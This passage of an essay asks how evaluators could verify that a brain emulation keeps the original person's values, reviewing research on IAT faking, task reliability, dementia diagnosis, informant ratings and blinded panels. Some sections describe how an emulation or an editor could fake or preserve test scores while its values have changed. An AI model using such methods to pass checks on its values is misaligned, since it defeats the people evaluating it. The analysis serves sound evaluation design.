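The Implicit Association Test (IAT) uses sorting speed as a sign of how strongly someone associates two ideas. In the extraversion version, words appear on a screen one at a time, and the subject sorts them with two keys. Some words refer to her ("me", "my") and some to other people. Others describe extraverts ("talkative") or introverts ("shy"). After some practice, she does blocks in which "me" words share a key with extraverted words, and blocks in which they share a key with introverted words. If she thinks of herself as extraverted, the first arrangement should be easier. The score is

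D = (mean time when "me" shares a key with introversion − mean time when it shares a key with extraversion) / standard deviation of the times

For the tax lawyer, evaluators could replace the extraversion words with words about achievement and care.

This score suits emulations better than one in plain milliseconds, which would change with the hardware. If a virtual hand adds the same delay to every response, the delay cancels in the subtraction. If the emulation runs uniformly faster than a brain, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink in proportion, so the score stays the same.

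Faking the IAT on first exposure seems to be almost impossible, according to *The Effect of Implicitly Incentivized Faking on Explicit and Implicit Measures*, but it gets easier with practice, and easier still for people who have learned a strategy. An emulation would remember taking the baseline test, so the IAT would not be new to it when it was retested. Röhner, Holden and Schütz (2022), in *IAT faking indices revisited*, show how well people can fake after one previous attempt. They analysed 750 people who took the extraversion IAT twice. The second time, about two-thirds had to imagine applying for a job and fake their scores, without being told how.

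People who wanted to seem introverted lowered their average D from 0.24 to −0.20, and people who wanted to seem extraverted raised it from 0.19 to 0.50. (The published table shows −0.24, apparently by mistake, since the groups did not differ at the start.) The control group stayed at 0.21. These shifts are about 1.0 and 0.8 standard deviations, at least as large as the 0.7 that Viswesvaran and Ones found when the same people answered questionnaires both honestly and while faking.

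Successful fakers mostly slowed down in either the block they would normally find easier or the one they would normally find harder, depending on the impression they wanted to give. A randomly chosen person faking introversion had slowed down more in the relevant block than a randomly chosen honest person 84 per cent of the time, and for faking extraversion the figure was 70 per cent. If these measures of slowing are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a rule that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people would catch about 41 per cent of those faking introversion and 18 per cent of those faking extraversion. Because the rule compares speeds with the baseline, an emulation on slow hardware could also look like a faker.

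Results are no more reassuring for the autobiographical IAT, a related test meant to show which of two statements about someone's past is true. The review *The autobiographical IAT* describes an experiment in which many participants guilty of a mock crime appeared innocent, but only after researchers had taught them to slow down. Later experiments exposed fakers using the ratio of their speed in the combined blocks to their speed in the practice blocks. But when Röhner and colleagues tried this ratio on people who had received no instruction, it did no better than chance.

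The IAT is also imprecise. Pennington, Birch-Hurst and colleagues (2025), in *Are we capturing individual differences?*, gave 147 people a race IAT twice, two to three weeks apart, and found a test-retest reliability of .49. Direct questions about racial attitudes had reliabilities of .70 and .77 in nearly the same group. With a reliability of .49 and a standard deviation of 0.35, a person's IAT score (D) has to change by about 0.69 for the change to count as reliable. For someone who started at the average score of 0.37, a preference for White people, a drop would have to reach −0.32, a preference for Black people of nearly the same size.

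Researchers also dispute whether the IAT measures what it is supposed to. *Uninstructed BIAT faking when ego depleted or in normal state* argues that IATs generally outperform self-report on sensitive topics, and mentions a short version on doping that predicted the results of biochemical tests. Pennington and colleagues note that the IAT's validity as a measure of individuals has come under intense scrutiny. In Röhner and colleagues' data, the IAT correlated at only .22 to .39 with an extraversion questionnaire before anyone faked. An evaluator could still compare the emulation's IAT results with the original's, but would not know which everyday behaviour a difference should affect.

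### Self-control tasks and the reliability paradox

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students four self-control tasks twice, about three weeks apart. In the Stroop task, people report the colour a word appears in, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. In the flanker task, they report which way an arrow points while neighbouring arrows point the same way or the opposite way. The score in both tasks is the average time on conflicting trials minus the average time on matching ones. In the go/no-go task, people press a key for three letters but not for a fourth, and the score is the number of wrong presses.

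In the stop-signal task, people identify a shape as quickly as they can, but try to hold back their response if they hear a tone. The tone comes 50 milliseconds later after each successful stop and 50 milliseconds earlier after each failed one, until people stop about half of the time. Subtracting the tone's average delay from the typical response time estimates how long stopping takes.

Experimenters value the Stroop and flanker tasks because nearly everyone shows the effect. Hedge and colleagues point out that this makes the tasks poor at ranking individuals. Reliability here is a share of variance:

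reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

A test can have low reliability even when its error is small, if the people taking it barely differ. The flanker score had a typical error of 15 milliseconds in both of the samples that Hedge and colleagues tested, but its reliability was .40 in the first and .57 in the second, because people in the second sample varied more. Ignoring shifts that everyone shared between sessions, these figures imply that people's true scores had a standard deviation of about 12 milliseconds in the first sample and 17 in the second.

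Subtracting one condition from the other makes the problem worse because it removes people's general speed. Experimenters want to remove it, but it accounted for most of the difference between people. In the first sample, the plain response time on matching trials had a larger error than the difference score, 24 milliseconds, but its reliability was .74 because people's general speed varied by about 40 milliseconds.

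For detecting a change in one person, the size of the measurement error matters more than how she ranks against other people. With an error of 15 milliseconds, the smallest detectable change in the flanker score is 42 milliseconds, however similar people are to each other. If a reconstruction error badly damaged the emulation's ability to ignore distractions, its score might well change by more than that. A task on which healthy people all score alike could reveal such damage without a baseline. But that task would be little use for detecting a modest change within the normal human range, as most changes of character probably are.

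In the second sample, the stop-signal task was less precise than a questionnaire. The stop-signal score had a reliability of .49 and an error of 35 milliseconds, so the smallest detectable change was 97 milliseconds, or about 2.0 standard deviations. The same students answered a questionnaire on premeditation, the habit of thinking before acting. It had a reliability of .85, so its smallest detectable change was 1.1 standard deviations. In the first sample, however, go/no-go errors were more reliable than the premeditation questionnaire, at .76 compared with .70.

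Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, compared questionnaires and tasks using a much larger battery. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* gives the average reliabilities as .80 for questionnaires and .45 for tasks. The questionnaire figure is for scores averaged over two sessions. If the task figure is too, the reliabilities for one session would be roughly .67 and .29. Reliability varied widely between tasks, and those that measure discounting (how much less people value a reward if they have to wait for it) were among the most reliable. Critics replied that abandoning tasks would be hasty, since some are reliable and predict behaviour that questionnaires miss.

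Self-control tasks are hard to fake only when the aim is to appear more self-controlled. An emulation with worse self-control than the original can't simply decide to stop faster, but one with better self-control could make deliberate mistakes to match her. Strategy also affects scores. Hedge and colleagues suspect that some participants slowed down in one stop-signal session, but not in the other, to give themselves more time to hear the tone.

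### Risk

In one common risk task, people inflate a simulated balloon. Each pump earns money but may burst the balloon, and the score is the average number of pumps. In another, people choose between lotteries, and researchers count the risky choices. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Reliability averaged .25 for behavioural tasks and .61 for self-rated willingness to take risks. The paper's model separates random error from lasting change, so the low figure for tasks does not mean that people's appetite for risk is unstable.

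Test-retest correlations for reports of how often people did something risky averaged .60, but ranged from .18 for ethical risks to .91 for smoking. An ordinary habit can therefore be a much better baseline than a laboratory game, provided the emulation can still practise it, and smoking may not be possible in a virtual body.

Risk measures also disagree with each other. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, Frey and colleagues (2017) compared 39 of them and found average correlations of only .03 to .13 between tasks, self-ratings and reported behaviour. Even two tasks may measure different things, so an emulation that pumps the balloon as often as the original did might still invest her savings quite differently.

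### Economic games

Economic games use money to measure how people treat others. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with a stranger who has no say, and the score is the amount given. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to return. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* scores trust as the amount a person sends in the trust game minus what they give in the dictator game, to separate the hope of a return from generosity. This is another difference score, so it may have the same weakness as the flanker score. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to pay into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. Some versions let players pay to punish those who contributed little.

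The social value orientation slider has six questions. Each offers a range of ways to divide points between oneself and another person, and the score is an angle:

angle = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

Someone who keeps 80 and gives 70 on average scores about 34 degrees. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* counts people above 22.45 degrees as prosocial, those below −12.04 as competitive (they will give up points to stay ahead), and those in between as individualists. When it sorted each answer into these categories, the results were fairly consistent across questions (.71), but consistency on who was competitive was poor (.47) across the three questions that offer a competitive choice.

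Results from economic games are only moderately repeatable. Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, cite retest correlations of .57 to .63 over six weeks and .36 over 124 days. In their own data from 22 studies, people who described themselves as helpful gave more in the dictator game, but the correlation was only .27. The link between games and behaviour outside the laboratory seems even weaker. *Variability in repeated economic games* cites a meta-analysis by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez that put the correlation at .14.

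Anybody can see which choice in the dictator game looks generous, so the only protection against faking is that generosity costs money. It is unclear how much this cost affects people's choices. Binder and colleagues compared studies in which participants knew the other players were fictitious with studies in which participants believed they were real. Willingness to share did not differ significantly between the two sets of studies. But the odds of sharing with players believed to be real could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.28 to 1.42 times the odds of sharing with fictitious ones, so this is weak evidence that real recipients make no difference. The comparison also does not show whether real money matters, because the studies varied the money separately.

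An emulation under evaluation has more at stake in the verdict than in the test itself. If passing would give it control of the tax lawyer's charity, giving away $100 in a dictator game is a cheap way to look like her. Its choice would be better evidence if the cost were comparable to the benefit of passing, or if it did not know it was being tested.

### Recovering precision

The table compares one session each for the original and the emulation, using the same calculation as for questionnaires. Changes are in standard deviations.

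| Measure | Reliability | Smallest detectable change | Chance of detecting a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad HEXACO trait (questionnaire) | .88 | 0.96 | 53% |
| Premeditation (questionnaire) | .85 | 1.07 | 45% |
| Go/no-go errors | .76 | 1.36 | 30% |
| Stroop | .66 | 1.62 | 23% |
| Economic game, six weeks | .60 | 1.75 | 20% |
| Race IAT | .49 | 1.98 | 17% |
| Stop-signal | .49 | 1.98 | 17% |
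| Economic game, 124 days | .36 | 2.22 | 14% |
| Risk task | .25 | 2.40 | 13% |

By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a task with a reliability of .49 would need eight sessions to match the HEXACO's .88, and a risk task would need 22. Whether longer sessions would work instead depends on the task. Hedge and colleagues found that the flanker and Stroop tasks also had mediocre reliability within a single session, so more trials should help. Stop-signal reliability was .82 to .89 between odd and even trials but only .36 to .49 across three weeks. The adaptive timing of the stop tone probably inflates the odd-even figures, but the gap suggests that much of the instability comes from differences between days, which only more days of testing can average out.

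Repetition also gives people practice at faking. If the original takes the IAT eight times to make a good baseline, her emulation starts with the memory of eight attempts. Evaluators could restore the emulation to the same saved state before each test, which would prevent further practice but not remove what the original had learned.

Better tasks may need fewer trials. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that a redesigned flanker task and a combination of the Stroop task with a similar one each gave reliable estimates for individuals in under 100 trials, compared with the 720 that Hedge and colleagues used.

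Joint modelling analyses all the trials together instead of reducing each person's results to an average. A hierarchical model, for example, estimates how much each person's results vary between trials and how much people differ from each other, then pulls each person's score towards the group average, moving noisier scores further. This can greatly improve estimates of how traits relate across a group. When Hedge and colleagues applied a simpler correction for unreliability, the correlation between stop-signal and go/no-go scores rose from .52 to .90. But such a correction adds no information about any one person. If a model pulls the original's and the emulation's scores halfway to the group average, it halves the difference between them along with the error, so a change is no easier to detect.

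Modelling helps an individual comparison only when it uses information that is lost in averaging. Drift-diffusion models combine speed and accuracy to estimate, for example, how quickly someone gathers evidence for a decision. Some of these estimates were among the more reliable task measures in Enkavi and colleagues' battery, but Hedge and colleagues consider it an open question whether the models make difference scores more reliable.

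Another option is to combine many measures. Frey and colleagues extracted a general risk factor from their 39 measures, and *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* gives its six-month retest reliability as .85. The behavioural tasks hardly correlated with the other measures, so most of that stability probably comes from the self-reports, which an emulation can fake.

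### Precision against resistance to faking

Even if a task with a reliability of .49 were impossible to fake, it would detect a shift of one standard deviation only 17 per cent of the time with one session each for the person and the emulation. A questionnaire measure of a HEXACO trait would detect the same shift 53 per cent of the time if every changed emulation answered honestly. The questionnaire would catch at least as many changed emulations as the task unless more than three-quarters of them faked well enough to pass as often as faithful ones do. Even this comparison favours the task, because error makes up more of the spread in its scores.

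More testing favours the behavioural task, because repetition reduces random error but not faking. With eight sessions each for the original and the emulation, the task would detect the shift about 80 per cent of the time. The questionnaire would detect nearly every honest case but still miss the fakers, so the task would do better if more than about a fifth of changed emulations were faking. Behavioural tests are therefore worth including only if the original has time for many sessions. Go/no-go errors and discounting look like better choices than the balloon task or the IAT, which is both imprecise and fakeable. None of these measures the lawyer's concern for patients very directly, so evaluators would also need to build tasks around her own values and establish their reliability from scratch.

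### When the alteration reaches behaviour

All of this assumes that the emulation itself is doing the faking. Reaction times are hard to fake because people have limited control over their own responses, but someone editing the brain model doesn't have that limitation. There is also no reason to think that choices are harder to alter than speech. *Economic and social values in the brain* reviews evidence on how people choose after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. If damage there can affect choices, an edit presumably could too.

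An edit that simply replaced the lawyer's values should affect what she does as well as what she says. A precise enough task could reveal it, unless the editor knew the task and preserved her old score. An imprecise task may miss the edit even without that precaution. An emulation with a shift of one standard deviation would pass a single test with a reliability of .49 about 83 per cent of the time. If the chance of an introduced change was 10 per cent before the test, a pass would lower it only to 8.8 per cent.

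Behavioural scores do have one advantage over questionnaire answers in a held-out record. The lawyer's emulation may remember that she called herself honest, but it can't remember that she took 640 milliseconds to sort a word, because she never knew. If evaluators keep the scores secret, an emulation that wants to imitate her won't know exactly which scores to match.

An editor could get round this by running an unedited copy of the emulation through the same tasks. If the copying worked, its scores would be close to the original person's, and the editor could adjust the altered version to match them. The editor would still need to guess which tasks the evaluators had chosen and find an edit that changes the emulation's values where it matters without changing its scores, and nobody knows how hard that would be.

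## How do clinicians detect a personality change the patient does not notice?

Neurologists regularly see patients whose personalities have changed but who sincerely say they haven't. Many have behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), a disease that destroys cells in the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes, typically starting in a person's late fifties. A patient may stop caring that his wife is ill, make crude remarks to strangers and give up the things he used to enjoy, while his memory still seems normal. Clinicians can't rely on his description of himself, just as evaluators can't rely on an emulation's description of itself if whatever changed its values also changed its view of itself.

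### The diagnostic criteria

Rascovsky, Hodges and colleagues (2011), in *Sensitivity of revised diagnostic criteria for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia*, set out the international criteria that clinicians still use. A "possible" diagnosis requires progressive deterioration and at least three of six features. Piguet, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Fourteen years later*, counted how many of 110 patients had each feature at their first visit to a Sydney clinic:

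| Feature | Example | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy or inertia | Gives up old interests | 89% |
| Loss of sympathy or empathy | Ignores other people's distress | 83% |
| Disinhibition | Rude or reckless behaviour | 81% |
| Changes in eating | Binges, or craves new foods | 81% |
| Repetitive or compulsive behaviour | Rituals, stock phrases | 53% |
| Poor planning and self-control on tests, with memory and spatial skills relatively spared | Fails a planning task but remembers a story | 15% |

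A "probable" diagnosis also requires a decline in everyday functioning and a brain scan showing shrinkage or low activity in the affected regions. A "definite" one requires a tissue examination or a known disease-causing mutation.

Rascovsky and colleagues applied the criteria to the records of 137 people whose autopsies had confirmed the disease. Of these, 86 per cent met the criteria for a possible diagnosis and 76 per cent for a probable one. Only 53 per cent met the 1998 criteria, which required all five core features. The reviewers knew the autopsy results, which may have helped them find the features. Because everyone had the disease, the study could not measure false alarms.

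Urso, Giannoni‐Luza and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis of behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, pooled nine studies that report both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the criteria identify, and specificity is the share of people without it whom they rule out. The last column is calculated for a clinic where 10 per cent of the people examined have the disease.

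| Criteria | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of positive diagnoses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 80% | 95% | 64% |
| 2011, probable | 90% | 85% | 40% |
| 2011, possible | 94% | 60% | 21% |

These estimates are rough, since each row is based on three or four studies, and the specificity of a possible diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 82 per cent. But clinicians using the newer criteria seem to miss fewer patients and raise more false alarms. Evaluators of an emulation face the same trade-off when they set a threshold.

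Frontotemporal dementia is still hard to diagnose. Piguet and colleagues want to loosen the cognitive criterion because few patients meet it. Urso and colleagues note that frontotemporal dementia still has no robust imaging or laboratory tests, unlike Alzheimer's disease. Genetic tests confirm only a minority of cases (24 of the 110 Sydney patients had a causative mutation). Pathologists examined the brains of 27 of the Sydney patients after death and found that 8 had Alzheimer's pathology instead, although their doctors had never changed the diagnosis. An emulation's evaluators would have no equivalent of an autopsy to check their verdicts against.

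### Delays and false alarms

Patients who notice nothing wrong have no reason to see a doctor. In Rascovsky and colleagues' sample, patients were first evaluated an average of 3.2 years after their symptoms began, and the illness lasted 7.8 years. The Sydney patients had been ill for 4.4 years. Doctors can also mistake apathy for depression and reckless spending for mania. About half of bvFTD patients first receive a psychiatric diagnosis, according to Urso and colleagues.

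Doctors also suspect dementia in people who don't have it. *Factors associated with true‐positive and false‐positive diagnoses of behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia* (Flavell, Ahern and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 patients at a specialist clinic in Brisbane. Other specialists had referred nearly all of them with suspected behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, but only 34 had it. Another 30 had psychiatric disorders, 28 had other neurological disorders, and 8 had no disorder but had troubles such as a failing relationship or a dispute at work. Misread scans of brain activity or blood flow contributed to 32 of the 66 false positives.

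The eight people without a disorder are the most instructive for emulations. Their relatives and friends reported nearly all of the typical behaviours about as often as the relatives of real patients did. Loss of empathy and repetitive behaviour appeared in every completed questionnaire, and disinhibition and apathy in 80 per cent. Flavell and colleagues suspect confirmation bias. Once a specialist has mentioned dementia, relatives and friends may see a rude remark or eating a bar of chocolate as a symptom. Somebody who hears that her friend's emulation may be damaged could easily make the same mistake. Eight cases are enough to show how wrong such reports can be, but too few to show how often this happens.

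Clinicians' own observations were much more specific. They saw typical behaviour, such as echoing other people's words or making impulsive remarks, in 68 per cent of the patients who had the disease and in only 2 of the 66 others, both of whom had another disease of the frontal lobes. The comparison overstates the clinicians' accuracy a little, since the same clinic made the final diagnoses. Still, it suggests that trained observers should meet the emulation too, although they would be looking for gross damage. A tax lawyer who has gone back to ranking achievement above her patients does not echo people's words, and a stranger would see nothing wrong with her.

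Waiting also helps clinicians, because the dementia gets worse. The Brisbane clinic followed doubtful cases for up to 63 months before deciding. A copying error might not change over time, so an evaluator could learn nothing by waiting.

### Brain injury and Phineas Gage

Traumatic brain injury, from a blow or a penetrating wound, can change someone's personality in an instant. Relatives commonly describe irritability, apathy, impulsiveness and a loss of tact. Patients often acknowledge a weak arm more readily than these changes. Relatives know when the injury happened, so they can compare the person before and after it, and they could do the same with the scan used to make an emulation. But a change after the injury may not come directly from the damaged tissue, because the person may also be in pain, out of work and dependent on others, which could make anybody irritable.

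Phineas Gage is the most famous case. In 1848, while he was working as a railway foreman in Vermont, an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of his skull. He survived, but his doctor, John Harlow, wrote that a capable, well-balanced man had become fitful, profane and impatient, and that friends found him "no longer Gage". The accident, his survival and Harlow's opinion are well documented, and we can say that Gage changed, but not by how much or for how long. Most of the evidence comes from Harlow, who published his main account of the change twenty years after the accident, when Gage was already dead. Nobody had measured Gage's personality before or after the accident, and nobody examined his brain when he died. He also spent several years driving coaches in Chile, which doesn't fit the popular picture of a permanently unreliable man and may mean that he partly recovered.

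### Measuring lost insight

Researchers measure a patient's lack of insight by comparing his answers with an informant's answers to the same questions. The informant, usually a spouse or another relative, rates the patient as he is now and as he was before the illness. The difference between those ratings estimates how much he has changed. The patient also rates himself as he is now, and the difference between his rating and the informant's current one estimates how much of the change he has failed to notice.

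Sollberger, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease*, used this method to study empathic concern, or how much someone feels for people in trouble. They tested 83 patients with five brain diseases and 19 healthy older people. Adding each group's average gap to the informants' average rating gives the average self-rating:

| Group | Informants' rating | Self-rating | Gap |
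|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 28.8 | 28.0 | −0.8 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 28.3 | 27.1 | −1.2 |
| bvFTD | 21.0 | 26.8 | +5.8 |
| Semantic-variant aphasia | 20.2 | 27.9 | +7.7 |

(Semantic-variant aphasia is a related disease that erodes knowledge of what words and things mean.) Families said the bvFTD patients had lost much of their empathy, but the patients described themselves as about as empathic as the healthy volunteers described themselves.

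The gap clearly differs on average between bvFTD patients and healthy people, but it is unreliable for identifying individual patients. Its standard deviation was 7.1 points among the patients and 4.4 among the healthy people. If the gaps are normally distributed, a cut-off that misclassifies 5 per cent of healthy people would identify only about 46 per cent of the patients.

Patients and informants differ even more when asked directly about change. In *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, 15 bvFTD patients and their informants rated how much the patient's behaviour had changed. The patients' median score for increased apathy was 1, compared with 38 from the informants. The median scores were 0 and 19 for disinhibition, and 8 and 41 for planning and self-control.

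Some patients' answers seem to reflect their past personality rather than their present behaviour. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* describes KR, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose self-description did not match how her daughter and a caregiver currently saw her, but matched how her daughter and son-in-law remembered her. KR could also describe her daughter's personality, but not that of the caregiver, whom she had met much more recently. She apparently kept her old knowledge of people, including herself, but could not update it. *Authenticity and brain health* suggests the same explanation for the lack of insight in bvFTD.

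Sollberger and colleagues say that Alzheimer's patients describe their own traits more accurately than bvFTD patients do. They cite *Self awareness and personality change in dementia* (Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2005), which compared 12 people with frontotemporal dementia, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy people.

KR's case is worrying for emulations. If she had completed a questionnaire before and after she fell ill, her answers might have matched, even though nobody had coached her or edited her beliefs. An emulation that had lost its empathy through an accidental error could match the original's self-ratings in the same way.

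### How far to trust an informant

Informants also disagree quite often with healthy people's descriptions of themselves. Henry and colleagues cite a study of 2,863 pairs in which a student and someone who knew the student well both rated the student on the HEXACO. The median correlation between self-report and informant report was .54 for the broad traits and .43 for the facets. The correlation was .61 for emotionality, .46 for honesty-humility and only .20 for sincerity. A friend's anxiety is easier to see than insincere flattery, which the friend will try to hide.

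*Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status* (Tolea and Galvin, 2020) found agreement of .43 for openness and .49 for agreeableness in 79 pairs of patients and caregivers, most of them dealing with dementia or milder cognitive impairment. The questionnaires and statistics differ from those in the student study, but agreement does not look dramatically worse for these patients than for healthy students. A gap between self-report and informant report is therefore weak evidence of lost insight unless it has grown.

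The same friend should rate both the original and the emulation, so that her personal standards largely cancel out. Comparing a friend's description of the original with the emulation's description of itself could hide a real change, because the two descriptions would differ somewhat even if nothing had changed. With an agreement of .54 and equal spreads, they would have to differ by about 1.9 standard deviations to pass the usual threshold for a reliable change.

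Clinicians seldom have a rating from before the illness, so they ask informants to remember what the patient was like, and those memories may be biased. A husband exhausted from caring for his wife may recall her as kinder than she was, because the contrast with the present is so painful, and he may also judge her present behaviour too harshly. Grief can bias judgments of an emulation in either direction. A widower may want his wife back so badly that he overlooks differences, or he may resent the copy and find fault with everything it says. Tolea and Galvin also mention that informants asked about a patient's lifelong personality often describe the person before the disease. If an evaluator asks a friend what the lawyer "is like", the friend could answer from thirty years of memories and hardly consider the emulation.

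Evaluators can avoid relying on informants' memories of the original by collecting ratings before the scan. Each informant describes the original while she is alive, and evaluators seal the answers so that grief can't alter them later. If informants do this twice, two weeks apart, evaluators also learn how consistent each one is. The same people later rate the emulation without seeing their earlier answers, though grief can still distort these later ratings.

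Repeated ratings would also reveal changes that began before the scan. *Personality change precedes clinical diagnosis of dementia of the Alzheimer type* (2005) describes 40 people who died without a diagnosis of dementia. Autopsies found Alzheimer's disease in 14 of them, and those 14 had changed in personality about as much as people with a diagnosis. Many originals would presumably be old or ill when scanned. If an emulation is less sociable than the original was in a baseline rating from five years earlier, the original may have become less sociable before the scan, and only a recent informant report would show this.

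Several informants are better than one, provided that evaluators don't average their ratings too soon. Suppose that two friends' ratings of the original correlate at .50. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of four such ratings would have a reliability of .80. But relatives can disagree because they see different sides of a person. The lawyer's sister sees her when she is tired and at home, while a junior colleague sees how she treats someone with no power over her. An evaluator should first compare each informant's rating of the emulation with that informant's own baseline, then combine the changes. If the colleague reports a sharp change and the sister reports none, the emulation may have changed only in how it behaves at work.

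### Which changes make someone seem a stranger

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked which changes make relatives feel that a patient is no longer the same person. They recruited 248 people through online support groups, about three-quarters of them spouses or partners of the patient. The patients had frontotemporal dementia (76), Alzheimer's disease (114) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, 58). ALS served as a comparison because it mainly destroys muscle control.

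| Relatives' average rating | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Still the same person underneath" (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Daily functioning impaired (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

All three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so severity does not explain the differences in the first two rows.

The participants also rated how much the patient had changed on 64 traits. Strohminger and Nichols took the 15 that people most associate with morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 that people least associate with it, such as creativity, sociability and humour. They estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted perceived loss of identity with the others held constant. On a scale where 0 means no relationship, moral change scored 0.73 and aphasia (trouble with language)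 scored 0.15. Memory loss, depression and change in the non-moral traits had no measurable effect. Moral change was also the only significant predictor among the Alzheimer's patients, whose most obvious symptom is forgetting.

The sample was large for this kind of research and the main result is strong, but each participant supplied both of the ratings being correlated. A wife who is angry with her husband may rate him as less loyal and also say that he seems like a stranger. Strohminger and Nichols tested a model in which the damaged relationship produced the sense of lost identity, and it fitted less well than a model in which the sense of lost identity damaged the relationship. But ratings taken at a single time can't show which came first. These diseases also seldom make people more honest or more compassionate, so the study mostly concerns moral decline. Relatives might object much less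 to an emulation that had become kinder.

Strohminger and Nichols conclude that perceived identity stays largely intact as long as core moral capacities do. This is a good reason to set the strictest tolerances for traits such as honesty and compassion, because changes in them would matter most to the people who live with the emulation. But honesty-humility is the broad HEXACO trait on which informants and self-reports agree least, so informants may be poor judges of the changes they would mind most.

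I think the feeling that someone is the same person doesn't measure how accurate a copy is. Strohminger says in Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* that someone can change quite a bit and still seem basically the same. An emulation that had lost ten years of memories would be a very bad copy, but on these results the family might not feel that they had lost the person. The aphasia result points to the opposite error. People who struggle to speak seem less like themselves even if their values haven't changed, and an emulation with a slightly wrong voice or a delay before each answer could seem like a stranger for equally superficial reasons. Evaluators should therefore ask informants what the emulation does and how it treats people, and record the feeling of recognition separately.

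### Blinded panels for an emulation

Flavell and colleagues' false alarms are a strong reason not to tell informants whether they are judging the original or the emulation. The simplest blinded test uses transcripts. Before the scan, interviewers hold many short conversations with the original about decisions, quarrels and requests for help, and keep the transcripts from the informants. After the scan, they hold similar conversations with the emulation. Editors remove references to dates, hardware and the scan, and the informants rate all the transcripts in random order.

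To measure how often the informants are right, the evaluators should include cases where they already know the answer. They can use unused conversations with the original as unchanged cases, but changed cases are harder to make. Altering copies of a person would be ethically dubious, and informants might recognize a language model's imitation by its style, which would make them look more perceptive than they are. A better method is to take a genuine transcript and rewrite only the choices, so that the lawyer turns away a frightened family but still uses her own turns of phrase. Before the scan, she can confirm that she would refuse to make the rewritten choice. Evaluators could also use recordings from before she changed her priorities as changed cases.

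Suppose an informant reads 20 changed and 20 unchanged transcripts and flags 14 of the changed ones and 4 of the unchanged ones. Her hit rate is 70 per cent and her false-alarm rate is 20 per cent. She then reads one of the emulation's transcripts. If the probability of an introduced change was 10 per cent beforehand, it rises to 28 per cent if she flags the transcript and falls to 4 per cent if she does not. Twenty changed transcripts give only a rough estimate of her hit rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. Across that range, the probability of a change when she does not flag the transcript would be between 1.6 and 7 per cent.

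Three informants with the same rates would lower it to 0.6 per cent if they all passed the emulation and made their errors independently. Their errors probably wouldn't be independent, however. If they read the same conversation and the altered value never came up in it, all three would miss the change. Giving each informant different conversations reduces this problem, and so does choosing topics on which the original had firm and unusual views.

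Transcripts leave out tone, timing and the give-and-take of conversation, so evaluators should add live sessions by text. The original will be dead by then and can't take part, but evaluators can run practice sessions with her while she is alive. Friends would exchange messages either with her or with an actor who has studied her letters, and say each time whether the other person's priorities had changed. This would at least identify friends who can't tell the difference. Blinding will sometimes fail in live sessions, particularly if the emulation mentions its situation, so informants should also guess which kind of case they were judging. If an informant guesses correctly much more often than chance, their ratings may reflect knowing the kind of case rather than noticing a change.

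The measured hit rate applies only to changes like those in the known cases. Friends who notice that an emulation refuses to help a frightened family could still miss that it defers slightly more to whoever runs the servers. The panel is also easier to deceive than a clinician watching a patient with bvFTD. Those patients don't try to seem like their former selves, because they don't know they have changed. An emulation that knew it had changed could remember how the original comforted a friend and imitate this throughout a conversation.

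## Can patterns of brain activity confirm who an emulation is?

Informants judge an emulation by what it says and does, which it may be able to control. Nobody consciously controls how much distant parts of the brain work together, so an emulation might be unable to fake a test based on brain activity. Researchers can already pick one person out of hundreds by comparing recordings of brain activity, a method known as brain fingerprinting, but it is much less clear whether the method can measure anything about that person's character.

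### From a scan to a profile

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. Preti, Van De Ville and Amico (2025) describe how researchers turn a scan into a profile. The researchers divide the brain into a few hundred regions and average the signal within each one to get one curve per region. They then correlate each pair of curves. Two regions have strong functional connectivity if their curves rise and fall together, even if no nerve fibre joins them directly. In Medical Xpress (2015), researchers compare this to how well two musicians keep time with each other, regardless of how loudly either one plays.

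N regions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a brain divided into 268 regions gives 35,778 correlations. The list of these correlations is the person's profile.

To identify someone, a computer correlates the list from a new scan with every stored list and picks the highest result. In this invented example, three people each had a scan on Monday and another on Tuesday:

| | Anna, Monday | Ben, Monday | Carla, Monday |
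|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Tuesday | .62 | .45 | .41 |
| Ben, Tuesday | .44 | .58 | .47 |
| Carla, Tuesday | .40 | .53 | .51 |

The computer identifies Anna and Ben correctly but mistakes Carla for Ben, so the identification rate is 67 per cent.

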